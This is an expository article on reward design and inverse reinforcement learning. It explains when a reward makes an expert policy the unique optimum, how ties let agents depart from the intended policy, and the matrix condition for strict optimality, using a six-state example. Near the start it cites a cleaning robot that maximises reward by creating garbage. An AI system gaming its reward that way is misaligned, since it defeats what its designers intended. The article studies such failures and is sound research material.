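# Strict and weak optimality in reward design: making the intended policy the only optimal one

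## Rewards, optimal policies and the two kinds of consistency

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error. A designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, and a learning algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the largest total over time. Reward design is the task of choosing a reward function so that an agent maximising it behaves as the designer intends.

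A reward function can make the intended behaviour optimal in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the intended behaviour is one of several that earn the largest possible total reward, so an agent that maximises the reward perfectly has no reason to prefer it to the others. In the stronger sense, it is the only behaviour that earns that total. Ties between behaviours are a different problem from the better-known one of rewarding the wrong thing, where an unintended behaviour scores higher than the intended one. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, repeats a textbook example of the better-known problem: a cleaning robot rewarded for the garbage it collects does best by making more garbage to collect.

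### The Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. Both sets are finite here. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the agent lands in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now has weight γᵗ, so later rewards count for less.

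A policy, written π, is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a randomised policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The expert policy is the one the designer wants the agent to follow, whether somebody has demonstrated it or only written it down. From here on, we assume it is deterministic.

Papers differ in what they let the reward depend on. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lets it depend on the state, the action and the next state. When the transition probabilities are fixed, this is no more general than a reward on states and actions, because averaging over the next state leaves every policy's value unchanged. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) uses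 a narrower form, R(s), which depends on the state alone. With this form, the designer cannot reward the agent for choosing an action, only for being in the states the action leads to. The formulas below use R(s).

The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V^π(s′)

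where the sum runs over all next states s′. In words, the value of a state is what it pays now plus the discounted average value of what comes next. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a first, whatever the policy prescribes, and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V^π(s′)

An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher long-run value, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. Skalse and Abate define a policy as optimal if it takes only optimal actions in every state. At least one optimal policy always exists. If two actions in a state tie for the highest long-run value, the agent can take either one, or choose randomly between them with any probabilities, without losing value. A single tie is therefore enough to produce infinitely many optimal policies.

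To check a given policy one does not need to know the best possible values in advance. As Komanduru and Honorio note, the Bellman principle gives a test that is both necessary and sufficient: π is optimal if and only if

Q^π(s, π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, a) for every state s and every action a.

The test involves only the policy's own action values. If no single change of action helps, no combination of changes helps either.

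### A six-state example

A six-state MDP is enough to show how this works. The agent has two actions in each of the choice states s1, s2 and s3. From s1 and s2 it can go to A or B, and the expert goes to A. From s3 it can go to B or C, and the expert goes to B. Every move always succeeds. A, B and C are absorbing states, each with one action that returns the agent to the same state. The discount factor is 0.5. The reward is 0 in the choice states and rA, rB and rC per step in A, B and C respectively. The designer can set only these three values.

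An agent in A receives rA at every step, with a discount factor of 0.5. The Bellman equation is therefore V(A) = rA + 0.5 · V(A), which gives V(A) = 2rA. Similarly, V(B) = 2rB and V(C) = 2rC. These values are the same under every policy because the agent has no choice in an absorbing state.

The action values in the choice states follow in one step. Going from s1 to A pays nothing at once and leads to a state worth 2rA one step later, so

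Q(s1, A) = 0 + 0.5 · 2rA = rA.

By the same calculation, going from s1 to B is worth rB, and the same holds in s2. In s3, going to B is worth rB and going to C is worth rC. With a discount factor of 0.5, the long-run value of each choice equals the reward per step at its destination. Another discount factor would multiply all these action values by the positive number γ/(1 − γ), which would not change their order.

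The expert's choice in s1 and s2 is optimal when rA ≥ rB, and its choice in s3 is optimal when rB ≥ rC. The expert policy is therefore optimal when

rA ≥ rB ≥ rC

and it is the only optimal policy when both inequalities are strict, rA > rB > rC. If rA = rB, the agent loses nothing by going to B from s1, from s2 or from both. If rB = rC, it loses nothing by going to C from s3.

### Reward design and inverse reinforcement learning

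Two lines of research ask which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and they come to the question from opposite ends.

In reward design, the policy is a goal. Devidze describes a teacher who has a target policy and replaces the environment's original reward function, which is often too sparse for fast learning, with a new one. The learner then updates its policy using the new rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe a designer, Alice, who first decides what she wants a learning agent, Bob, to do and then looks for a reward function that conveys it. Abel and colleagues separate these stages because the second can fail even when the first succeeds.

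In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. This requires an assumption about how the two are connected, and the simplest is that the agent's policy is optimal. Skalse and Abate mention two applications, the study of animal behaviour and imitation learning, where a machine copies a demonstrator. They point out that the standard of success depends on the purpose. Finding the demonstrator's real reward function matters a great deal if the purpose is to learn what a person wants, but it matters little for imitation, as long as the inferred reward helps the machine to imitate.

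Under the assumption of optimality, both lines of research seek the same set, which contains all reward functions for which the given policy passes the Bellman test. Recent papers, including *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), call it the feasible set. Its size is a problem for the observer, who cannot tell from the policy alone which member is the true reward. The designer has no true reward to find and is free to choose any member that has the right consequences when an agent maximises it. Those consequences vary because the members differ in which other policies they make optimal.

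### Weakly consistent and strictly inducing rewards

A reward function is weakly consistent with the expert policy π if π is optimal under it, possibly along with others. It is strictly inducing if π is the only optimal policy. In terms of action values, a weakly consistent reward satisfies the Bellman test as it stands. A strictly inducing reward satisfies the same test with the sign changed:

Q^π(s, π(s)) > Q^π(s, a) for every state s and every action a other than π(s).

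The strict inequalities all hold exactly when π is the only optimal policy. If they hold, π is optimal and π(s) is the only optimal action in each state. An optimal policy takes only optimal actions, so no other policy is optimal. If π is optimal but one of the inequalities is only an equality, two actions tie in that state, and a policy that takes the other action there is also optimal. Every strictly inducing reward is also weakly consistent, but not the other way round.

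The six-state example has three choice states with two actions each, so there are eight deterministic policies. The table shows how many of them are optimal under each of five rewards.

| rA, rB, rC | Optimal from s1 and s2 | Optimal from s3 | Optimal deterministic policies | Relation to the expert policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | A | B | 1 | strictly inducing |
| 1, 0, 0 | A | B or C | 2 | weakly consistent only |
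| 1, 1, 0 | A or B | B | 4 | weakly consistent only |
| 0, 0, 0 | A or B | B or C | 8 | weakly consistent only |
| 0, 1, 0 | B | B | 1 | not consistent |

The second row is a reward that a designer might well write, given only for reaching A, the best destination. It singles out the correct action in s1 and s2 but not in s3, from which the agent cannot reach A. The last row also has a single optimal policy, but it is the wrong one, since it sends the agent to B from every state.

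Whether a designer should care about the difference depends on how one assumes the agent breaks ties. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) assumes the worst case, in which the agent may pick any policy whose score is at or near the maximum and the designer must be content with whichever one it picks. A reward therefore fails this requirement if bad behaviour scores at or near the maximum, even if good behaviour does too.

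Whether an optimal policy is unique also depends on where we measure optimality. The definitions above require the right action in every state. Another standard considers only the total reward from the agent's starting point. Skalse and Abate observe that a policy can reach the highest possible total while choosing badly in states it never visits. Suppose that the agent in the example always starts in s1. Its total then depends only on what it does in s1, so even with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, four deterministic policies share the maximum. Abel and colleagues use the starting-point standard, under which a reward function realises a single chosen policy only if that policy's value at the start is strictly higher than that of every other deterministic policy. With s1 as the fixed start, no choice of rA, rB and rC could achieve this. Banihashem and colleagues avoid the difficulty in their formulation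 of the problem of forcing a target policy by requiring the agent to agree with the target only in the states the target visits. Optimality in every state is more convenient for the example because it does not depend on where the agent starts.

### The all-zero reward and degeneracy

The extreme case of weak consistency is a reward function that is zero everywhere. All values and action values are then zero, so every inequality in the Bellman test becomes 0 ≥ 0, and the reward function passes the weak test in every environment and for every expert policy. Komanduru and Honorio call this solution degenerate and of no practical use because it makes every policy optimal.

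Excluding the all-zero reward does not remove the problem, because any constant reward also makes every policy optimal. If every state gives the same reward c, every policy is worth c/(1 − γ) from every state. Amin and Singh (2016) prove a more general result in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They show that adding a constant to the reward of every state, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged in every environment. A constant reward is the all-zero reward plus a constant, so it has the same optimal policies. The theorem also implies that these changes keep a strictly inducing reward strictly inducing and do not break ties between optimal policies.

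A reward function that is not constant can also fail to favour any policy in a particular environment. In the six-state example, if A, B and C each give a reward of 5 and the choice states give 0, every choice leads to a reward of 5, so all eight policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate call a reward function trivial if all policies have the same expected total reward under it, as they do under the all-zero function.

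Such solutions also arise in computation. Kim and colleagues restrict attention to rewards that are non-negative and sum to one, which rules out the all-zero function but still allows the uniform reward, which assigns the same small number to every state and action. They warn that a solver given only the weak constraints may return a reward of this kind, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties.

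Amin and Singh show that an observer can never rule out the all-zero reward, even after any sequence of experiments in different environments, because an agent with that reward is indifferent between all behaviours and may act in any way. An observer who accepts only strictly inducing rewards takes a risk that a designer does not, since this may exclude the true reward if the demonstrator was indifferent at some point.

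Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the observation that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is ill-posed to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, named the problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal.

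Degeneracy in this sense means that many rewards fit the same policy. It differs from a tie, in which several policies are optimal for the same reward. Requiring strict optimality removes ties but leaves much of the degeneracy. In the six-state example, every triple of rewards in strictly descending order is strictly inducing, including 2, 1, 0 and 10, 9, −4. To choose among the many rewards that fit, Ng and Russell preferred those that separate the observed policy as much as possible from its alternatives, which they could express as a linear program.

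## How an agent can leave the expert policy while maximising the reward

Under a weakly consistent reward, an agent can depart from the expert policy and still earn the maximum reward. When two actions tie for best, the reward does not determine which one the agent takes. The choice usually depends on a detail of the software or the training run, so the agent may follow a policy the designer never chose.

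### What breaks a tie

When a problem is small enough to solve exactly, the order in which the programmer listed the actions often decides which of several equally good actions the agent takes. A program computes the value of each action and calls an argmax function, which returns the position of the largest value. According to the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, its argmax returns the first position when several values tie for the largest. In a forum thread about PyTorch, a machine-learning library, titled *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of version 1.6.0 got the last position instead, and another user recalled that version 1.7 had fixed this. Upgrading a library could therefore change an agent's policy even if the reward stayed the same.

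If the agent learns by trial and error, its initial estimates and the order in which it tries actions also affect which policy it learns. Many such agents keep an estimate of each action's value and, after each try, move it part of the way towards the value they observed. Suppose two actions are each worth exactly −1 and both estimates start at −2. The first action the agent tries then has the higher estimate, so an agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate will never try the other one. If both estimates start at 0, each try lowers the estimate for the action taken, so the agent switches between the two actions and its final policy depends on when training stops.

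In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates the action values, and an update based on a few experiences can shift the estimates in many other states. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this changes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimate. In a typical agent learning to play Atari video games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when performance had levelled off, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states.

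Most of these changes were not swaps between equivalent actions, and giving the agents extra, redundant actions hardly affected how often the policy changed. An algorithm that widens the action gap reduced the rate substantially. This suggests that estimation noise is large enough to reverse small but real differences in value. If so, it can certainly decide a tie. But the effect depends on the type of agent. When Schaul and colleagues solved toy problems exactly, using a table of values instead of a network, the policy changed little more than it had to.

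### The loss in the six-state example

Suppose the true rewards in the six-state example are A = 1, B = 0 and C = −10. These are strictly descending, so the expert policy is the only optimal one. An observer who sees the policy but not the rewards infers A = 1, B = −1 and C = −1, which a later section shows is the output of a standard linear program for IRL. The expert policy is also optimal under the inferred rewards, since 1 ≥ −1 ≥ −1. In s1 and s2, going to A is worth 2 more than going to B, but in s3 both choices are worth −1.

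An agent that maximises the inferred rewards may therefore go to C from s3. The value of each choice equals the reward per step at its destination, so under the true rewards going to C is worth −10 and going to B is worth 0. Choosing C instead of B lowers the discounted value by 10, and tossing a fair coin between them lowers it by 5 on average. Both policies still maximise the inferred rewards.

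If we add 0.01 to C's inferred reward, C becomes strictly better than B in s3, and every agent that maximises the inferred rewards chooses C. If we subtract 0.01 instead, B, the expert's choice, becomes strictly better.

| Inferred rA, rB, rC | Optimal from s3 | Loss from s3 under the true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1.01 | B | 0 |
| 1, −1, −1 | B or C | between 0 and 10, depending on how the agent breaks the tie |
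| 1, −1, −0.99 | C | 10 |

Changing one inferred reward by 0.02 raises the loss from 0 to 10. The section on language-model training covers a theorem by Xu on this kind of discontinuity.

With C at −1.01, the reward is only just strictly inducing, so an agent that stops learning once it is within 0.01 of the best possible total could still go to C. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) raise this as a general objection to requiring only that the optimal policy be unique. An exactly optimal policy is almost impossible to compute in practice, so people settle for a nearly optimal one, and any other policy might be nearly optimal even when the optimal policy is unique.

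### Why the expert's optimality does not limit the loss

The size of the loss depends on C's true reward, which does not appear in the conditions on the inferred rewards. In s3, the Bellman test requires only that B's inferred reward be at least as high as C's, however large the gap between their true rewards. If C's true reward were −1,000, the expert would still go to B, and the observer would see the same policy and infer the same rewards, but the loss would be 1,000.

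Lazzati and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single choice between a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup. The expert's true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup, so she always eats the muffin. Two candidate rewards both give the muffin 0.99, but the first gives the cake 1 and the soup −1, while the second gives the cake −1 and the soup 1. Under either candidate, the expert's choice falls short of the best by 0.01, so her behaviour fits both equally well. An agent that maximises the first candidate eats the cake and loses 0.01 in true reward, while an agent that maximises the second eats the soup and loses 2.

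Raising the muffin's reward to 1 in both candidates makes the expert's choice exactly optimal under each, but it ties with the cake under one and with the soup under the other. Lazzati and colleagues point out that, in general, any policy can tie with the expert's, with no guarantee on how it performs under the true reward.

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes the same gap geometrically. The rewards that make a given policy optimal form a region with flat faces. The region's boundary contains rewards that also make other policies optimal, some of which may be bad for the person whose values matter. In the six-state example, the region is rA ≥ rB ≥ rC, and the inferred rewards lie on the face where rB = rC.

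Brown and colleagues also state that an agent can safely maximise its own reward if every policy that is optimal under that reward is also optimal under the human's. The inferred rewards (1, −1, −1) fail this condition because they make C optimal from s3 and the true rewards do not. They would meet it if C's true reward were 0, the same as B's. The agent could then go to C without losing any true reward, and there would be no reason to remove the tie.

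### Matching the expert's value instead of its policy

Apprenticeship learning, a branch of imitation learning, assumes that a policy can differ from the expert's and be just as good. It aims to do about as well as the expert under the true reward, even though nobody has written that reward down.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that describe the state, and w is a list of unknown weights. For a car, the features might include whether it has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of each feature, and the policy's value from the start is w · μ(π). The difference in value between a policy π and the expert policy π_E therefore satisfies

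|w · μ(π) − w · μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖.

If the weights have length at most 1 and the two policies' feature expectations are within δ of each other, the policies' values are within δ too. This holds for all such weights, so there is no need to find the true weights.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin, then adds a policy that is optimal for those weights. It stops when the margin is at most δ. A suitable random mixture of the listed policies then has feature expectations within δ of the expert's.

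The guarantee applies to this mixture, not to the rewards found along the way. Training a new agent on one of those rewards would bring back the problem of ties. Lazzati and colleagues similarly describe the reward in many such algorithms as merely a mathematical tool for computing a policy close to the expert's.

In the six-state example, suppose the three features record whether the agent is in A, B or C, and the agent starts in s3. The expert's feature expectations are (0, 1, 0), and those of an agent that goes to C are (0, 0, 1). Feature matching therefore rules out going to C, although the inferred rewards do not.

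Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, aim for a policy at least as good as the expert's. They assume that the true reward is a weighted average of known basis rewards, with weights that are not negative and sum to one. Their method, LPAL (linear programming apprenticeship learning), compares a policy with the expert's under each basis reward and makes the worst of these comparisons as favourable as possible:

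maximise over π the smallest value of Vⁱ(π) − Vⁱ(π_E) over all i,

where Vⁱ is the value under basis reward i. The result cannot be negative, because the expert's own policy scores zero. It can be positive, in which case the agent outperforms the expert. Syed and colleagues accept that the learned policy may be very different from the expert's. On this view, an agent that leaves the expert policy without losing true value has not failed.

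### Where value matching breaks down

This argument works only if the features capture everything the true reward depends on. Abbeel and Ng show that if the features miss part of the reward, the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest amount missed in any state, but that amount can be large. Suppose the six-state example has only two features, one for being in A and one for being in either B or C. Going from s3 to B then produces the same feature expectations as going from s3 to C, so an agent can match the expert's feature expectations exactly and still lose 10.

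*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies this kind of mismatch. In one example, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The expert walks to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the last two cells. A learner that can detect only the middle cell could match the expert's feature expectations equally well by walking to the left-hand end, where the rewards are lowest.

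To measure the danger, Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk ρ. It is the largest change in true value that a change of length 1 in the feature expectations can cause without the learner being able to detect it. With the true weights scaled to length 1, a learner that matches the expert in the features it can see loses at most

ρ · ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π)‖.

When the learner cannot tell B from C in the six-state example, ρ is about 0.70 and the distance is √2, which gives a bound of 0.995. The true weights (1, 0, −10) have length 10.05 before scaling, so the bound is 10 in the original units, which is exactly the loss from choosing C.

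Value matching also needs data that reflect how often the expert visits each state. Syed and colleagues assume that the demonstrations are the expert's trajectories in the environment. In *ROIL*, Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) give an example where this assumption fails and behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's action state by state, does better than IRL. They compare behaviour cloning with LPAL and with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which seeks a policy whose visits to states and actions resemble the expert's.

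Doko and colleagues use an environment with two states. In the first, one action always moves the agent to the second state, while the expert's action does so only some of the time. The second state has a single action. The data contain one demonstration from each state, so behaviour cloning recovers the expert policy immediately. LPAL and GAIL, however, wrongly estimate from these data that the expert spends half its time in each state. The possible visit frequencies can be described by a number ξ, where ξ = 1 corresponds to the expert and ξ = 0 to always taking the other action. Each method's loss is lowest at ξ = 0.5 (for GAIL, without its optional entropy term). Both methods therefore produce a policy that sometimes takes the wrong action, even though the data include the right one for every state.

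The cause is the wrong state frequencies, not a tie in the reward, so the example doesn't show how often ties do harm. The problem goes away with suitable data. LPAL did very well on a 40-by-40 grid when the demonstrations came from the expert's own trajectories. Ignoring the frequencies is not always better, either. Robust offline imitation learning (ROIL), proposed by Doko and colleagues, considers every policy that agrees with the demonstrated actions and guards against the worst case. It recovers the expert policy in the two-state example. In another example, the starting state has no demonstration, and its two actions lead to states with rewards of 1 and −1. All the demonstrations come from the state with reward 1, which strongly suggests that the expert went there, but ROIL gives the two actions equal probability.

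A policy that matches the expert's value in one environment may also fail to do so in another. If the agent in the six-state example always starts in s1, the tie in s3 does no harm, because no other state leads to s3. It can do harm only if the starting state changes. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains a related result about inferring a reward from two experts in different environments. Unless the environments satisfy a certain condition, some rewards that fit both experts lead to a suboptimal policy in a third environment.

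Finally, value matching requires a true reward for comparing policies. A designer who has written down a policy may have no such reward, or may need that exact policy, for example because other vehicles plan their routes around the robot's. Komanduru and Honorio (2021) argue in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward that fails to single out the expert policy can be useless for replicating that policy, even if it is good enough for achieving similar value.

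## When a policy can be made uniquely optimal, and when it cannot

A designer who wants exactly the expert policy needs a strictly inducing reward, which makes that policy the only optimal one, but some policies have no such reward. Whether one exists depends on the environment's transition probabilities and on what the reward is allowed to depend on. For rewards that depend only on the state, a single matrix condition determines whether one exists.

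### The matrix condition

Ng and Russell derive the condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose there are n states, and write R and V for the columns that list their rewards and their values under the expert policy. Let P_E be the n-by-n matrix whose row for state s, written P_E(s), lists the probability of each next state when the agent takes the expert's action in s. The row P_a(s) does the same for another action a. The Bellman equation for all states at once is then

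V = R + γ P_E V.

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP_E)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and so

V = (I − γP_E)⁻¹ R.

The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals the sum I + γP_E + γ²P_E² + …, and its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows the expert's policy. The value of s is therefore the sum, over all states s′, of the reward in s′ times the expected discounted number of visits to s′.

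The next step is to compare the expert's action in s with another action a. Both pay R(s) at once, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, drops this shared term at the start of the derivation. What remains is the difference in where the two actions lead:

Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a) = γ (P_E(s) − P_a(s)) V = γ (P_E(s) − P_a(s)) (I − γP_E)⁻¹ R.

The Bellman test requires this difference to be at least zero. Assume γ is positive, since with γ = 0 the future counts for nothing and a reward on states cannot influence any choice. The factor γ in front then does not affect the sign, so the expert policy is optimal exactly when

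(P_E(s) − P_a(s)) (I − γP_E)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every state s and every other action a.

Everything to the left of R depends only on the environment and the expert policy. Komanduru and Honorio call this row of n numbers F(s, a). Each entry is the number of extra discounted visits that one state receives if the agent takes the expert's action in s instead of a and follows the expert afterwards. The difference in long-run value between the two actions is γ F(s, a) · R.

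In the six-state example, going from s1 to A instead of B produces two more discounted visits to A and two fewer to B. The entries of F for A, B and C are therefore (2, −2, 0). The entries for the choice states are zero because no agent returns to them. With γ = 0.5, the difference in value is 0.5 · (2rA − 2rB) = rA − rB, as before.

### Why one-step deviations suffice

The matrix condition compares the expert policy only with one-step deviations, which are policies that differ from it in a single state. With 20 states and 4 actions, this gives only 60 inequalities, although there are more than a trillion deterministic policies. Komanduru and Honorio state without proof that the expert policy is the only optimal one if the inequalities are strict. The proof is short and also shows why checking one-step deviations is enough.

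Take any other policy σ, which may differ from the expert policy π in many states. Let Wₙ(s) be the value, starting from s, of following σ for n steps and π after that. With n = 0 the agent follows π throughout, so W₀ = V^π. With n = 1 it takes one action from σ, so W₁(s) = Q^π(s, σ(s)).

If the inequalities hold, a single action from σ never helps, so W₁ ≤ W₀ in every state. Following σ for two steps means taking one step with σ and then collecting W₁ instead of W₀. Since W₁ is no higher than W₀ anywhere, W₂ is no higher than W₁. The same reasoning applies at every further step, so the sequence never rises. It approaches V^σ, because discounting shrinks the importance of whatever happens after n steps. Therefore

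V^σ(s) ≤ Q^π(s, σ(s)) ≤ V^π(s) for every state s,

and π is optimal.

Suppose that the inequalities are strict and that σ takes a different action from π in some state s. The second inequality above is then strict in s, so σ earns less than π from s and is not optimal. A randomised σ that departs from the expert's action in s with probability p > 0 is not optimal either, because it loses at least p times the action gap in s, which is the amount by which the expert's action beats the best alternative.

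Conversely, if another action ties with the expert's in some state, a policy that takes that action there is also optimal. Following this policy for one step and the expert's afterwards gives every state the same value as following the expert's throughout, so following it for any number of steps does too. The expert policy is therefore the only optimal policy exactly when every inequality is strict.

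The proof uses two facts. Higher values tomorrow never lower the value today, and repeatedly applying a policy's one-step update leads to that policy's value. Stachurski, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, use the same facts in a much more general setting with infinitely many states. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) applies the argument to policy improvements. If taking one step of a new policy and then returning to the old one is at least as good as the old policy in every state, following the new policy permanently is at least as good as taking that one step. An algorithm that keeps making such changes therefore never lowers the policy's value.

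The inequalities must hold in every state, including those the expert never visits. Suppose the expert stays in state x and receives a reward of 1 per step, which is worth 2 with a discount factor of 0.5. The agent could instead move to y, where the reward is 0. The expert policy's action in y is to stay, but another action leads to z, where the reward is 10 per step forever. Changing only the action in x lowers the agent's value from 2 to 1. Changing only the action in y leaves its value from x at 2, because it never reaches y. Changing both raises its value from x to 6. The inequality fails only in y, where staying is worth 0 and moving to z is worth 10.

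### Points and a hyperplane

Komanduru and Honorio interpret the matrix condition geometrically. Each F(s, a) is a list of n numbers, so it is a point in n-dimensional space. A reward function R is also a list of n numbers, and the points x with R · x = 0 form a hyperplane through the origin, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The product F · R is positive if the point F lies on the same side of the hyperplane as R, and zero if it lies on the hyperplane. Finding a reward therefore means finding a hyperplane through the origin that has all the points on one side. The reward is strictly inducing if none of the points lies on the hyperplane itself.

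Such a hyperplane exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If some weighted average of the points is the origin, then for any reward R the same weighted average of the products F · R is zero. The products therefore cannot all be positive, and no strictly inducing reward exists. If the origin lies outside the hull, the point of the hull nearest to the origin is a strictly inducing reward. In the six-state example, the points are (2, −2, 0) and (0, 2, −2), and the nearest point is halfway between them, at (1, 0, −1). Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C make the expert's choice better by 1 in every choice state.

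Komanduru and Honorio divide all problems of this kind into three regimes. Small changes to the six-state example produce all of them.

| Expert's choices | Condition on the rewards | Position of the origin | Rewards that make the expert optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | rA ≥ rB ≥ rC ≥ rA | inside the hull | only those with rA = rB = rC |
| A over B in s1, B over A in s2, B over C in s3 | rA = rB ≥ rC | on the edge of the hull | infinitely many, all with ties |
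| A over B in s1 and s2, B over C in s3 | rA ≥ rB ≥ rC | outside the hull | infinitely many, strict if rA > rB > rC |

In the top row, s2 offers a choice between A and C instead of A and B, and the expert goes to C. The expert's choices then form a cycle, and numbers assigned to the three destinations can reproduce them only if all three are equal. The middle row keeps the original options, but the expert goes to A from s1 and to B from s2. Each of these choices is easy to reward by itself, but together they force A and B to tie. The bottom row is the original example.

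For problems like the one in the top row, only rewards under which all policies tie can pass the test. Komanduru and Honorio conclude that no non-zero reward makes the expert policy optimal, which is too strong if taken literally. Every row of transition probabilities sums to 1, so the entries of each F sum to zero, and a constant reward always gives F · R = 0. Their 2021 paper uses the same fact about the rows and works in a space with one dimension fewer. "Inside the hull" must therefore mean inside it within the space that the points span.

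Komanduru and Honorio point out that when the origin lies on the edge of the hull and the transition probabilities are estimated from data, a small estimation error can push the origin into the hull or out of it, and no finite number of samples can rule this out. Take the middle row of the table, and suppose that one in 100 moves from s2 to B ends in C according to the estimates. The only rewards that then appear to work are those with A, B and C all equal. Suppose instead that the estimates have one in 100 moves from s2 to A ending in C. Rewards of 1 for A, 0.995 for B and 0 for C now appear to be strictly inducing, because going to A from s2 seems to be worth only 0.99. In the true environment it is worth 1, so the agent goes to A and departs from the expert policy. To exclude such cases, Komanduru and Honorio assume a positive minimum margin, called β-strict separability, which a later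 section covers.

### Paying for the expert's actions

All of these failures disappear if the reward may depend on the action as well as the state. Pay 1 whenever the agent takes the expert's action and 0 otherwise:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and R(s, a) = 0 for every other action.

An agent that follows the expert earns 1 at every step, so the value of every state is 1/(1 − γ). An agent that takes another action once and then returns to the expert policy earns 0 now and 1 at every later step, which is worth γ/(1 − γ). The difference is

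1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1.

The action gap is 1 in every state that offers a choice, regardless of the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Every deterministic policy therefore has a strictly inducing reward, including the policy with circular choices.

Kim and colleagues give a geometric description of rewards on states and actions that explains why this is always possible. They represent a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The expected total reward is proportional to the dot product of this list and the list of rewards. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid shape with flat faces. The rewards that make the expert optimal form the normal cone at the expert's point, which is the set of directions in which no other point lies further out. If the agent may start in any state,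 each deterministic policy has its own corner. Each corner is the single furthest point in some directions, and those directions are the strictly inducing rewards. Rewards that depend only on the state are a small subset of all possible rewards and may include none of these directions.

The action-copying reward adds no information beyond the policy itself. To write it, the designer must already know the right action in every state, and could therefore program the agent to take those actions directly. The reward may still be useful for training an agent that learns only from rewards.

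This matters most when the environment changes. One reason to learn a reward function, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), is that a small change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, whereas a reward function can carry over. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, likewise regard the reward as the most transferable definition of a task. Suppose the six-state example gains a new state, s4, from which the agent can go to A or C. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for being in A, B and C send the agent to A without further work by the designer, but the action-copying reward has no entry for s4. Or suppose someone rewires the controls in s1 so that the button that led to A now leads to B. An agent with the rewards on states learns to press the other button, while an agent with the action-copying reward keeps pressing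 the old one and ends up in B.

The action-copying reward also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Going to C from s3 lowers the agent's reward by 1, just as going to B from s1 does, even if C is a disaster and B a minor inconvenience. An agent that cannot follow the policy perfectly therefore has no reason to prefer the minor mistake to the serious one.

Still, the construction shows that, for a deterministic policy and a standard that requires the right action in every state, a strictly inducing reward can fail to exist only because the form of the reward is limited. Designers often accept such limits deliberately, since a reward that describes outcomes helps explain why the expert's actions are good.

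### Actions with the same consequences

Under a reward on states alone, two actions that lead to the same next states with the same probabilities always tie. The rows P_E(s) and P_a(s) are then identical, so F(s, a) and its product with any reward are zero. Conversely, F(s, a) is zero only if the two rows are identical, because the matrix (I − γP_E)⁻¹ is invertible. Komanduru and Honorio exclude identical rows by assumption.

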